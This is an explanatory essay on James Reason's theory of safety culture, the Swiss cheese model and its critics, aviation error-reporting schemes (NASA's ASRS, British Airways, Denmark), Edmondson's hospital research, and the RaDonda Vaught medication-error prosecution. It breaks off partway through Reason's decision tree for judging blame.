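# James Reason's components of safety culture: informed, reporting, just, flexible and learning

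## Reason's account: how accidents pass through defenses, and why culture matters

Safety culture is the set of shared values and working practices that determine how an organization deals with its hazards. One of the most influential accounts of it comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who died in February 2025, aged 86. Reason held that a safe organization is, for practical purposes, an informed one, whose managers and staff know what could go wrong and how well they are protected against it. That knowledge depends on people reporting their own errors, managers treating those people fairly, authority passing to experts when necessary, and a willingness to change when the findings show it is needed. He developed the idea with airlines and the oil industry, and later applied it in hospitals.

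Reason's account of safety culture rests on a theory of how accidents happen, which grew out of his interest in everyday slips. Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020) that one afternoon in the early 1970s he was making tea when a cat demanded food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The slip interested him because it was not random. He had mixed up two similar routines that he was doing at the same time. He began to record such errors and got his wife and students to do the same. By 1982 he was arguing that everyday slips differ little from some of the errors that precede disasters, such as the 1977 runway collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. If the errors are alike, the difference in their consequences must come largely from the circumstances in which people make them.

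The organizational half of the theory came from other people. In their memoir *James Tootle Reason* (2026), Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues describe a seminar in Exeter in January 1987 and the conversation in a hotel bar afterwards, where the sociologist Barry Turner and colleagues pressed Reason to include organizations in his account. Turner had found from British accident inquiries that disasters build up inside organizations over long periods. Also in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub to represent the successive layers of a plant and its protection, and Reason added the holes.

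### Layers, holes and near misses

In an individual accident, one person or a small group is often both the cause and the victim, as when a roofer misses a rung and breaks a leg. An organizational accident has many causes, involving people at several levels of an organization, and it can harm people who had nothing to do with the operation. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, attributed the difference to how much protection there is against the hazard. The roofer works close to the hazard with little protection. A reactor or an airliner has defenses in depth, which are many different protective layers that back one another up. Some are hardware, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and containment walls. Others are procedures, training, drills, and the pilots and control-room staff themselves. A single human or technical failure will hardly ever get through all of these layers, so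 organizational accidents are very rare and several things must go wrong together to produce one.

Holes in the layers come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects appear almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by designers, managers or maintainers, and they can go unnoticed for years. If a pilot misreads a badly lit dial, the misreading is an active failure and the bad lighting is a latent condition. Reason first called these conditions latent "errors" but changed the word on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, a manager who moves money from maintenance to training may be making a sensible choice that still weakens a defense.

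Reason's *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors, compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time although more keep coming. Latent conditions are the swamps where they breed. Nobody can foresee exactly what the next slip will be, but an inspector can find latent conditions such as an unworkable procedure or an unreliable alarm before anyone gets hurt.

In the Swiss cheese model, each defensive layer is a slice, each weakness is a hole, and an accident is a path through holes that line up. (Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, proposed the cheese image in the early 1990s.) People who know only the drawing tend to miss Reason's point that the holes move. They open, close and change position, for example when a tired operator finishes work or a technician disconnects an alarm for testing and then reconnects it. Holes from active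 failures mostly close quickly, while those from latent conditions may stay open for years. An accident needs only a brief alignment, so an organization may have come close to one many times without any visible sign. Because the holes move, an audit records only where they were on the day it was done.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In the picture, either the path went through some slices before a later one stopped it, or it went through them all but nobody was there to be harmed. Reason counted near misses among the "free lessons" that show where the holes are. Pidgeon and colleagues draw from the model the stricter rule that an organization should never let a situation degrade until only one barrier stands between it and disaster. By that rule, an event that got past four of five barriers is alarming even if it caused no harm.

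People do not always recognize near misses. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book on organizational accidents, Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme drew more suggestions from the workforce, but accidents did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, participants learned how to identify and interpret critical incidents. The severity of injuries then fell by 56 percent, though accidents happened as often as before. The study dealt mainly with individual accidents, so it does not show how well near misses warn of organizational accidents.

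### Why culture reaches every layer

Many layers give strong protection only if they fail independently. Suppose a plant has four defenses and each fails one percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail at once with probability (1/100)⁴, or one in 100 million. If one defense becomes ten times more likely to fail, the risk rises tenfold, to one in 10 million. If all four do, it rises ten thousandfold, to one in 10,000. The figures are invented, but the same multiplication applies to any others, so a cause that weakens every layer is far more dangerous than a bad fault in one.

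Reason argued in 1998 that culture can weaken all of a complex system's defenses. These defenses are so varied and so scattered through the organization that only something equally widespread can affect them all, and even people who disagree about culture in other respects agree that it extends everywhere. He concluded that a nuclear plant is more vulnerable to a poor safety culture than a mine is. Miners can see what might kill them and will mostly stay wary whatever management thinks. Reactor operators are far from the hazard, run a system that no one person fully understands, and may go years without a serious event.

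When managers neglect training and procedures, front-line staff make more errors, and when everybody understands that production comes first, they break more rules. Careless maintenance and poor equipment leave longer-lasting gaps in the defenses. Reason considers it worst when people find a gap and leave it open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said that there was no excuse for not putting the books first, but "there was always something else more pressing."

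It is harder to establish how much of the difference between safe and unsafe organizations comes from culture. In the 1997 chapter, Reason pointed to the world's airlines, which fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. But in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied among them by a factor of 42, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. Reason accepted that national and company resources play a part, but he attributed "the lion's share" to culture. He reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, without measuring any airline's culture, and airlines also differ in their airports and regulators.

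Reason's 1998 claim that only culture can affect every layer of defense can also be challenged. A flood or a budget cut can disable several layers at once. Reason listed cost-cutting among his "cultural drivers" of accidents, which defends the claim but makes it partly a matter of definition. The weaker claim, that culture is one of the few things that can affect every layer, is enough to support what he built on it.

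### How the five components depend on one another

Social scientists disagree about whether an organization's culture consists of its members' beliefs (something the organization "is") or its structures and practices (something it "has"). Reason thought both were necessary but concentrated on practices. He believed that managers can rarely argue adults out of their values but can change how they work, and that beliefs may follow. He therefore divided safety culture into parts that an organization could build.

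Reason began with wariness, or "not forgetting to be afraid," which safety researchers also call chronic unease. It fades easily where accidents are rare, because safe operation gives people nothing to notice. Reason argued that in the absence of accidents, the best and perhaps only way to sustain it is to gather the right data. This requires a safety information system that collects, analyzes and circulates data on incidents, near misses and the state of the organization's defenses. An organization has an informed culture when its managers and operators have current knowledge of what determines the safety of the whole system.

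Much of the data has to come from people who work next to the hazard, and much of it concerns their own mistakes. An informed culture therefore needs a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their errors and near misses. Trust does the most to encourage reporting, though confidentiality, quick feedback and easy forms also help.

Trust in turn depends on how the organization handles blame. In a just culture, people are trusted and encouraged to report, and they know where acceptable behavior ends. Reason did not want a "no blame" culture, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working under the influence of drugs, deserve punishment, and colleagues lose faith in management when the culprits go unpunished. To find the limit of acceptable behavior, he borrowed the substitution test from Neil Johnston, an airline training captain and human factors specialist, and built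 it into a decision tree. The test is whether a comparable person in the same situation would probably have acted the same way. If so, blaming the individual only hides what is wrong with the system.

In a flexible culture, control passes from the ordinary hierarchy to the specialists on the spot during an emergency, and returns to the hierarchy afterward. Reason took this idea from research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, demanding operations for years with very few serious failures. Shifting control this way depends on respect for the skills of the workforce, especially those of first-line supervisors, and Reason warned that earning this respect requires a heavy investment in training. The last component is a learning culture, in which the organization is willing and able to draw the right conclusions from its data, and willing to act on them even when that means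 major reform.

In the 1997 chapter, Reason treated the reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures as subcomponents that together produce an informed culture, which he equated with safety culture as far as organizational accidents are concerned. The familiar list of five therefore combines four components with the result they produce. Some of these are more closely connected than others. If staff are no longer treated fairly, they stop reporting, and without reports managers are guessing. Flexibility is linked more loosely to the rest, through a shared respect for front-line staff. The 1998 paper develops only the reporting and just cultures.

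The scheme assumes that small events will occur. Reason proposed the safety information system for industries with too few accidents to learn from, such as commercial aviation, where the rate of fatal accidents had stood at about one per million departures for 25 years. These industries still have plenty of incidents. If a hazard produces no accidents and no recognizable near misses, the organization has only what Reason called proactive checks on its "vital signs," and it must already know which signs to check.

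### Chernobyl

Reason used the Soviet nuclear industry as his example of an organization without any of this. To persuade citizens that nuclear power was perfectly safe, the authorities released no information about incidents or accidents, even to people in the industry who needed it. Reason quoted the nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people did not tell each other about accidents at nuclear stations, so nobody could learn from them.

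In April 1986 the staff of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test that was supposed to make reactors safer. If a plant lost its outside power, its diesel generators would take some minutes to start, and the engineers wanted to know whether the still-spinning turbine could drive the cooling pumps until then. Other stations had declined the test because it meant bypassing safety systems. During the night an operator's error let the reactor drop to a power level at which this design could run out of control. The crew carried on, disabled one safety system after another, and recognized the danger only in the last minute before the explosions. Reason attributed much of this to the operators' attitude. In his view they had never learned to be afraid. They had just won an award for output, and their social standing was close to that of cosmonauts.

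The term "safety culture" came out of the international review of the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) advisory group on nuclear safety introduced it in its 1986 summary report, according to the foreword of the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Reason dated the idea itself to 1980 and credited the agency with giving it authority. He thought less of the agency's definition, under which plant safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance." This definition describes an ideal without explaining how to reach it, which the components were supposed to do.

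Later evidence contradicts part of Reason's account. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, told NEI Magazine that in 1989 he had warned the head of the Soviet nuclear regulator about information contradicting the official Soviet report to the IAEA. When the advisory group re-examined its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), it kept its general conclusions but gave more weight to the reactor's design. The operators did put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. But Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a review of the accident's lessons 30 years on, relays the finding that on several vital points they broke no rule, because none had been written. Nobody had told the operating organization why low power was so hazardous in this type of reactor.

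This makes the crew look less reckless, but it strengthens Reason's theory. Another crew that knew as little might well have done the same, so the operators come closer to passing the substitution test than Reason's account suggests. The deepest holes in the defenses were latent conditions, and an industry that kept its accidents secret had little chance of warning the people on shift about them.

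### Critics of the Swiss cheese model

One complaint is that the model gives investigators no guidance on what to count as a slice or a hole in a particular cockpit or hospital ward. Even people familiar with the model interpret it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who used it. Most knew that a slice is a barrier and a hole is a failure, but only half understood the arrow as a path leading to an accident. Only 30 percent identified an active error as a hole, and few thought of adding a barrier to make the system safer.

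Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model's looseness lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss an accident using the same drawing. That is a fair defense of the model as an aid to discussion, but it does not help the investigator. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model in that sense.

Erik Hollnagel, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, who each developed a rival approach to safety, have all called Reason's model too linear. Leveson described it as a new version of H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino theory, in which one falling domino topples the next until somebody is injured. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rightly rejects this comparison by distinguishing sufficient causes from necessary ones. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, one barrier's failure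 doesn't cause the next to fail, and no single failure is sufficient to cause the accident, but each is necessary because the accident would not have happened if any one barrier had held.

Dekker has a better objection, which he repeated in *Pure Reason*, a 2025 tribute written after Reason's death. The model shows holes but not how they gradually form as people under pressure let one precaution after another slip. It also encourages managers to add more layers of defense. Some hospitals tried to prevent medication errors by giving nurses bright vests printed with "do not disturb", but according to Dekker, colleagues then interrupted those nurses more often because they were easier to find.

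A new layer can change the behavior that the other layers depend on. Hopkins grants that barriers are often not fully independent but does not think the model is at fault. Yet Reason's argument about culture depends on a common influence that makes barriers fail together, and the famous drawing does not show it. In 1995 Reason published a version with feedback arrows and a separate place for culture, but he soon abandoned it, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that uses it.

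If every error has causes higher up and further back, an investigation has no natural place to stop. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the pendulum "may have swung too far" toward contributions remote from the accident in time and place. Mark Young and colleagues argued in 2004 that rigid use of the model can turn an inquiry into a witch-hunt for "latent offenders", even though the main cause is sometimes simply human error.

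Any accident has countless conditions without which it would not have happened, and Hopkins limits the search to those that somebody was in a position to control. This excludes absurd candidates, such as the victim's not having stayed at home that day, but keeps a board's decision of ten years earlier, which was also under somebody's control. The rule can still keep prevention separate from punishment. The substitution test applies to managers as well as front-line workers, and a decision may belong on the list of things to change even though most competent managers, knowing what the board knew then, would have made it too.

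## Getting pilots to report their own errors: NASA's and British Airways' systems

People rarely volunteer to report their own mistakes. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason listed the reasons: the extra work, doubt that managers will act on the report, a natural wish to forget the incident and, above all, fear of reprisals. He then looked at two aviation schemes that had overcome these obstacles. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) covers the whole United States, while the British Airways Safety Information System (BASIS) served a single airline.

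### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The American scheme followed a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the system's newsletter, recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no means of telling other airlines' pilots.

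The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the program, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

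A typical report describes something small. In one published in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (August 2026), the pilot of a light aircraft flying up the California coast called the controllers responsible for the airspace around Monterey at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under the outer part of that airspace, turned to stay close to land, and then realized that the aircraft was half a mile inside the core area without the required radio contact. It left after about a minute. The pilot blamed their own loss of awareness, the decision to fly under the airspace instead of over it, and poor radio reception south of Carmel, which they had noticed for many years. In Reason's terms, the pilot reported both an active failure and a latent condition, whereas a radar recording would have captured only the violation.

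NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles such a report. The reporter submits it online or by post, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Otherwise the analysts look for any hazard that needs urgent attention, group the report with others about the same event, and decide whether it needs a full analysis. If it does, one of them may phone the reporter to clarify details.

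This call is possible because the top strip of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, sometimes including the date, flight number and airline. They enter the coded account in a public database and destroy the original.

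When a report points to a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake a closed area for an open one. Alerts are rare, and NASA cannot compel anyone to act on them. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts. In an account NASA published in August 2026, a controller described a jet and a small aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro airport in New Jersey, and wrote that controllers "have been screaming about this for years."

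### The terms of immunity

The Monterey pilot has two kinds of protection. NASA will not give the FAA the report or the pilot's name, and a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use such reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. The FAA might still learn of the violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller who saw it on radar. In that case the pilot can rely on a waiver, whose current terms stand in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA regards the filing of a report as "indicative of a constructive attitude." It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but "neither a civil penalty nor certificate suspension will be imposed" if the pilot meets four conditions:

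- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she noticed it or should have noticed it.

A pilot can use the returned strip as proof for the last condition. Under the third, a pilot who has relied on the waiver once probably cannot do so again for five years, because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. The scheme excludes accidents, so it protects people who report near misses but not once somebody gets hurt. It also leaves open how to judge whether an act was deliberate, which is the hard part of a just culture.

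The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Pilots and others evidently trust the arrangement. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, more than 30,000 in all of 1995, and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, and the total since 1976 was more than 2.3 million. Some of this growth, however, occurred because airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their own internal programs.

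### British Airways' system

British Airways wanted to use its reports to manage its own flights, so it could not hand them to a neutral agency in the same way. From 1990 it required flight crews to file an air safety report, with the pilots' names on it, after any event that affected safety. In return the airline promised that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported. It reserved the right to do so in rare cases where the employee had taken a risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken, a standard close to the substitution test.

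Staff graded each event by its severity and how likely it was to recur, which gave a risk category from A (severe) to E (minimal). A serious event that was unlikely to recur got a C, as did a trivial one that was very likely to. A monthly bulletin of 18 to 20 pages listed the incidents with their grades. It also showed pilots whether the airline was still investigating an incident, had found a remedy but not yet applied it, or was monitoring whether the remedy worked.

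The safety reports covered technical faults and procedures well but gave little information about why crews had acted as they did. In 1992 the airline began inviting every pilot who filed one to fill in a voluntary, confidential questionnaire. The head of safety services promised in writing to destroy each form once his staff had processed the data. They received 550 usable replies in the first year.

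The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. Pilots had to say whether they had made a "slip" or a "mistake", two categories from Reason's psychology of error, and then answer yes or no to a list of possible causes such as tiredness or a misleading manual. Several pilots complained about the negative tone. Many did not understand the difference between a slip and a mistake, so the airline's analysts doubted some of the answers. In 1995 the airline replaced the questionnaire with open questions in plain language, such as how the crew had first responded and whether all the information they needed had been clearly available. A dozen volunteer analysts from the flight crews took over the classification, which some 3,500 pilots and engineers had previously done in their own ways. The new system took more staff time, but the results were much more consistent and covered problems missing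 from the old list.

British Airways also collected data that did not depend on anyone's honesty. Its Special Event Search and Master Analysis (SESMA) scanned the flight data recorder of every flight for events outside safe limits. Technical managers and a representative of the pilots' union discussed the more serious events each month. If an event was serious enough, the union representative talked to the crew without identifying them to the managers. The airline still needed pilots to explain what had happened, because a recorder can show that an aircraft came in too fast, for instance, but not that the captain was distracted or that the co-pilot was afraid to speak up.

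### The five conditions

Reason concluded that five features determine the number and quality of reports an organization gets. The first three create trust, and the other two give people a reason to make the effort.

| Condition | NASA's system | British Airways' system |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from discipline | Waiver of penalties for inadvertent violations, if reported within ten days | Discipline only for risks that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken |
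| Confidentiality | Names removed, original destroyed | Names on safety reports, but a confidential questionnaire and unnamed flight data |
| Separation from those who punish | NASA collects, the FAA enforces | A safety department inside the airline |
| Quick, useful feedback | Returned receipt, alerts, monthly newsletter | Monthly bulletin with the state of each remedy |
| Ease of reporting | Online or postage-free form | Questionnaire rewritten without jargon |

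Protection from discipline comes first because few pilots will report an error if they expect to be punished for it. Confidentiality also matters because colleagues and journalists can make life unpleasant for a pilot who reports one. Separating the office that collects reports from the one that disciplines pilots makes these promises believable. Pilots might not trust an office that did both, even if it kept its word. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped run the two schemes, warned that disciplining even one person because of a report could stop the flow of reports.

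They also explained that full anonymity is usually a poor solution because analysts cannot telephone an anonymous reporter, managers may dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker, and in a small company everyone can guess who wrote it. Removing the reporter's name later avoids the first two problems and reduces the third.

Reason based his list of five features on what two successful schemes had in common. He did not compare them with schemes that failed, so he could not establish that all five are necessary. British Airways' scheme only partly fits the list. Its main safety reports carried names and went to the pilots' own employer, yet the number filed each year more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. A credible promise not to punish may make up for weak separation between those who collect reports and those who can discipline pilots, at least where employees already have some trust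 in the company and a union to defend them.

### Denmark's law

Denmark provides a better test because it changed the rules for people who were already doing the work. Danish pilots had long filed reports, but the press could obtain them and prosecutors could act on them. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter. A new law came into force in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that the law made it illegal not to report a safety occurrence and illegal for the authorities to disclose a report. No one could be prosecuted on the basis of their own report.

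The Danish protection has limits much like the American ones. According to a guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an international panel of airlines, unions, air traffic services and regulators, the controller or pilot must report within 72 hours, and the event must not be an accident or involve sabotage or substance abuse. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote to every controller and held briefings, where many controllers asked whether their reports would really stay confidential. It also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who replied to each person when the report arrived and again when the analysis was finished.

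In the first year Naviair received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Many of the new reports dealt with kinds of event that controllers had not reported at all under the old system, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports from pilots, who already had a working system, rose by more than 75 percent.

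These are still large increases, and no one thinks Danish controllers began making three times as many errors. If the real number of separation losses stayed about the same, controllers had been reporting only about a third of them before the law. But the law introduced a duty to report at the same time as the protection, so the counts cannot show how much each contributed.

### What a report count measures

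Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found the same problem in hospitals. She studied drug errors in eight units and expected fewer where leadership and working relationships were better. Instead, the units whose members rated their nurse manager most highly had the highest rates of detected error. According to CIO Insight's *Forgive and Remember*, the gap between the best and worst units was more than tenfold.

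Edmondson then had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without telling this person what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses regarded mistakes as normal and were not afraid to tell the manager about them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse under a punitive manager who recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old." Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them, and that willingness to report may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

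The number of recorded errors is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share recorded. Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and records 10 percent of them, while a better ward makes 50 and records 60 percent. The first ward would have 10 errors on file and the second would have 30, so a hospital director who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the first ward was better.

Edmondson had only eight units and no independent count of undetected errors, so she could not separate the two influences directly. Later findings do not always match hers. A systematic review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, found that four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. This is compatible with her explanation, since a good unit may cut its errors by more than it increases its reporting, but it means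 that nobody can assume a high count is good news. Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine that the differences lay between small work groups within the same hospital and were not an effect of "organizational culture." If she is right, an airline or hospital can have a reporting culture in one team and none in the next, and an overall figure will not show the difference.

Organizations can easily interpret the number of reports in whichever way flatters them. When reports to NASA rose sharply in 2023, the agency called this a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports in the American charter industry fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs the reporting program, saw "encouraging signs" that safety measures were working (*2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*). But ACSF also said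 it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue," and earlier that year it had cautioned that employees might be taking part less. The trade publication AIN (2025) thought this could be the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA remained high.

NASA's reports fell by 39 percent in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show that each flight became safer. In its 2026 review, ACSF considered its data good enough to direct attention to where risk is concentrated, but not to measure how much the risk had changed.

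A low number of reports is especially suspect where people have reason to keep quiet. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A relative of one of the victims told The Washington Times (2026) that none of the military pilots questioned at the official hearings had ever filed a safety report. She suspected that they feared retribution from their commanders. Whatever their reason, the absence of reports was not evidence that the route was safe.

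A count that mixes trivial and serious events can mislead, even if it does not depend on voluntary reports. Runway incursions occur when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the total number in the United States fell slightly in 2025, while the most serious cases rose by 44 percent.

### Whether reporting makes anyone safer

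More reports are useful only if they lead to fewer or milder accidents, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Reason cited Swedish workplace studies from a 1993 review by Stephen Guastello, but these give limited support, because injuries became less severe only after workers had learned to recognize critical incidents. Training may be as important as any of the five conditions, since even an employee who trusts the system and has an easy form to fill in will not report something that looks normal.

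British Airways had a more encouraging result. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports it graded as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds. Pilots were filing far more reports by then than when the scheme began, so growing reluctance to report probably doesn't explain the fall. However, the airline assigned the grades itself, partly by estimating how likely each event was to recur, so more optimistic grading could explain part of the fall. Events picked up by the flight data recorders would have been a better check, but Reason gave no figures for them.

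NASA says the number of accidents its system has prevented is unknowable. The rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation is of little help in estimating it, because by Reason's account the rate had barely changed in 25 years, and NASA had been collecting reports for most of that time. Particular changes are easier to trace to reports. For example, reports contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight such as takeoff and landing.

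## Where blame begins: the RaDonda Vaught medication error

A promise not to punish honest errors does little good unless people know which errors count as honest. The FAA's immunity for pilots who report their own violations excludes deliberate acts and all accidents. A similar rule for nurses would not have helped RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. In December 2017 she gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. She told the doctors as soon as she found out, but the patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide.

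### The wrong drug

Charlene Murphey, aged 75, entered the hospital on December 24 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later, she was improving and staff were preparing to discharge her. She went to radiology for a full-body scan and told the technicians she was claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs health insurance for older Americans, inspected the hospital ten months later. Its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) contains the inspectors' findings. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, a physician's blog post, quotes at length from the inspectors' interviews with Vaught and others.

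Vaught was the "help-all" nurse that day, assisting colleagues wherever they needed her, and she was also training a new nurse. Murphey's own nurse asked her to take the sedative, Versed, down to radiology. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerized medicine cabinet, but the cabinet listed drugs by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. When she could not find it, she used the override, which lets a nurse take out drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. She typed "VE" again while talking to the trainee and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those needed for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. A pharmacist had approved the Versed order ten minutes earlier, so a search for midazolam would probably have found it.

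Vaught missed several warnings. A message in a red box on the screen said that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's red cap was printed with "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT." Vecuronium is a powder, unlike Versed, which is a liquid, and Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without checking the name. She put the vial in a bag, wrote "Versed" on the bag, asked for directions to a department she had never visited, gave the injection and left.

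Radiology's nurses had declined to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring. A technician told the inspectors that he or she had raised this with Murphey's nurse, who replied that monitoring was unnecessary. The technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. She had been alone for perhaps half an hour when a hospital transporter found her unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage, and she died early the next morning after doctors took her off the ventilator. By then another nurse had noticed the name on the vial, and Vaught had gone straight to Murphey's room to tell the doctors that the mistake was hers.

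### What the hospital did

That evening a doctor noted in Murphey's chart that an incorrect drug might have contributed to her collapse. Hospital policy required doctors to notify the county medical examiner of any death from a medication error. A doctor called the examiner, but CMS found no record that the doctor mentioned the error. According to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*, the doctor appears to have attributed the death to bleeding and dismissed any medication error as "hearsay."

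The hospital fired Vaught on January 3, 2018, for not following the "five rights" of medication (right patient, drug, dose, route and time), according to a timeline from UT Law CLE, a legal education program. That month the hospital also reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from speaking publicly about the error. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital did not tell state or federal regulators about the error, although the law required it to. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip in October 2018.

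Hospital managers had made some changes. From March 1, nurses could no longer get vecuronium by override. They could still use an override to get rocuronium, another paralyzing drug, because managers thought a delay in an emergency would be more dangerous. Staff training began the same month. CMS nevertheless concluded that the hospital had not analyzed the event thoroughly or done enough to prevent another. HealthLeaders (2018) reported that the agency threatened to stop Medicare payments for patients admitted after December 9 and did not accept the hospital's plan of correction until November 29.

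Under this plan, a nurse who wanted any paralyzing drug had to type "PARA", and the screen displayed a warning that the patient must be on a ventilator. These measures would have made Vaught's error very unlikely, but the hospital did not adopt them until eleven months after the death, when outsiders already knew about it. Like the airline that warned only its own pilots before the crash of TWA Flight 514, Vanderbilt did not share the lesson with others, but Vanderbilt had a legal duty to report.

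### The prosecution

The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation opened a criminal inquiry. One of its agents, Ramona Smith, testified that she had investigated only Vaught's error, not the hospital's actions. She also testified that the state's Department of Health thought the hospital "carried a heavy burden of responsibility," but a department lawyer had said it could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. The department had at first closed Vaught's licensing case without action, but it reversed that decision. According to EBSCO, the state nursing board revoked her license in July 2021.

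At Vaught's trial in March 2022, the prosecution argued that she had ignored her training and abandoned her patient. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* quotes the prosecutor comparing her to a drunk driver, but "worse." Her lawyer called her a scapegoat for the hospital's faulty cabinets. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

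Vaught had faced up to eight years in prison. Kelman (2022) reports in *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to three years probation* that Judge Jennifer Smith instead gave her three years' probation in May, and that the conviction would be removed from her record if she completed it. The judge called the error "a terrible, terrible mistake" and noted that Vaught had shown remorse, had no criminal record and would never work as a nurse again.

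### Reason's decision tree

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason offered a decision tree for judging how much blame an unsafe act deserves. Most accidents involve several such acts, often by different people, and he wanted investigators to assess each one separately.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Were the actions intended? | Go to question 2 | A slip or lapse: go to question 3 |
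| 2. Were the consequences intended? | Sabotage or other deliberate harm | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Was an unauthorized substance involved? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if the person took it for a medical condition | Go to question 4 |
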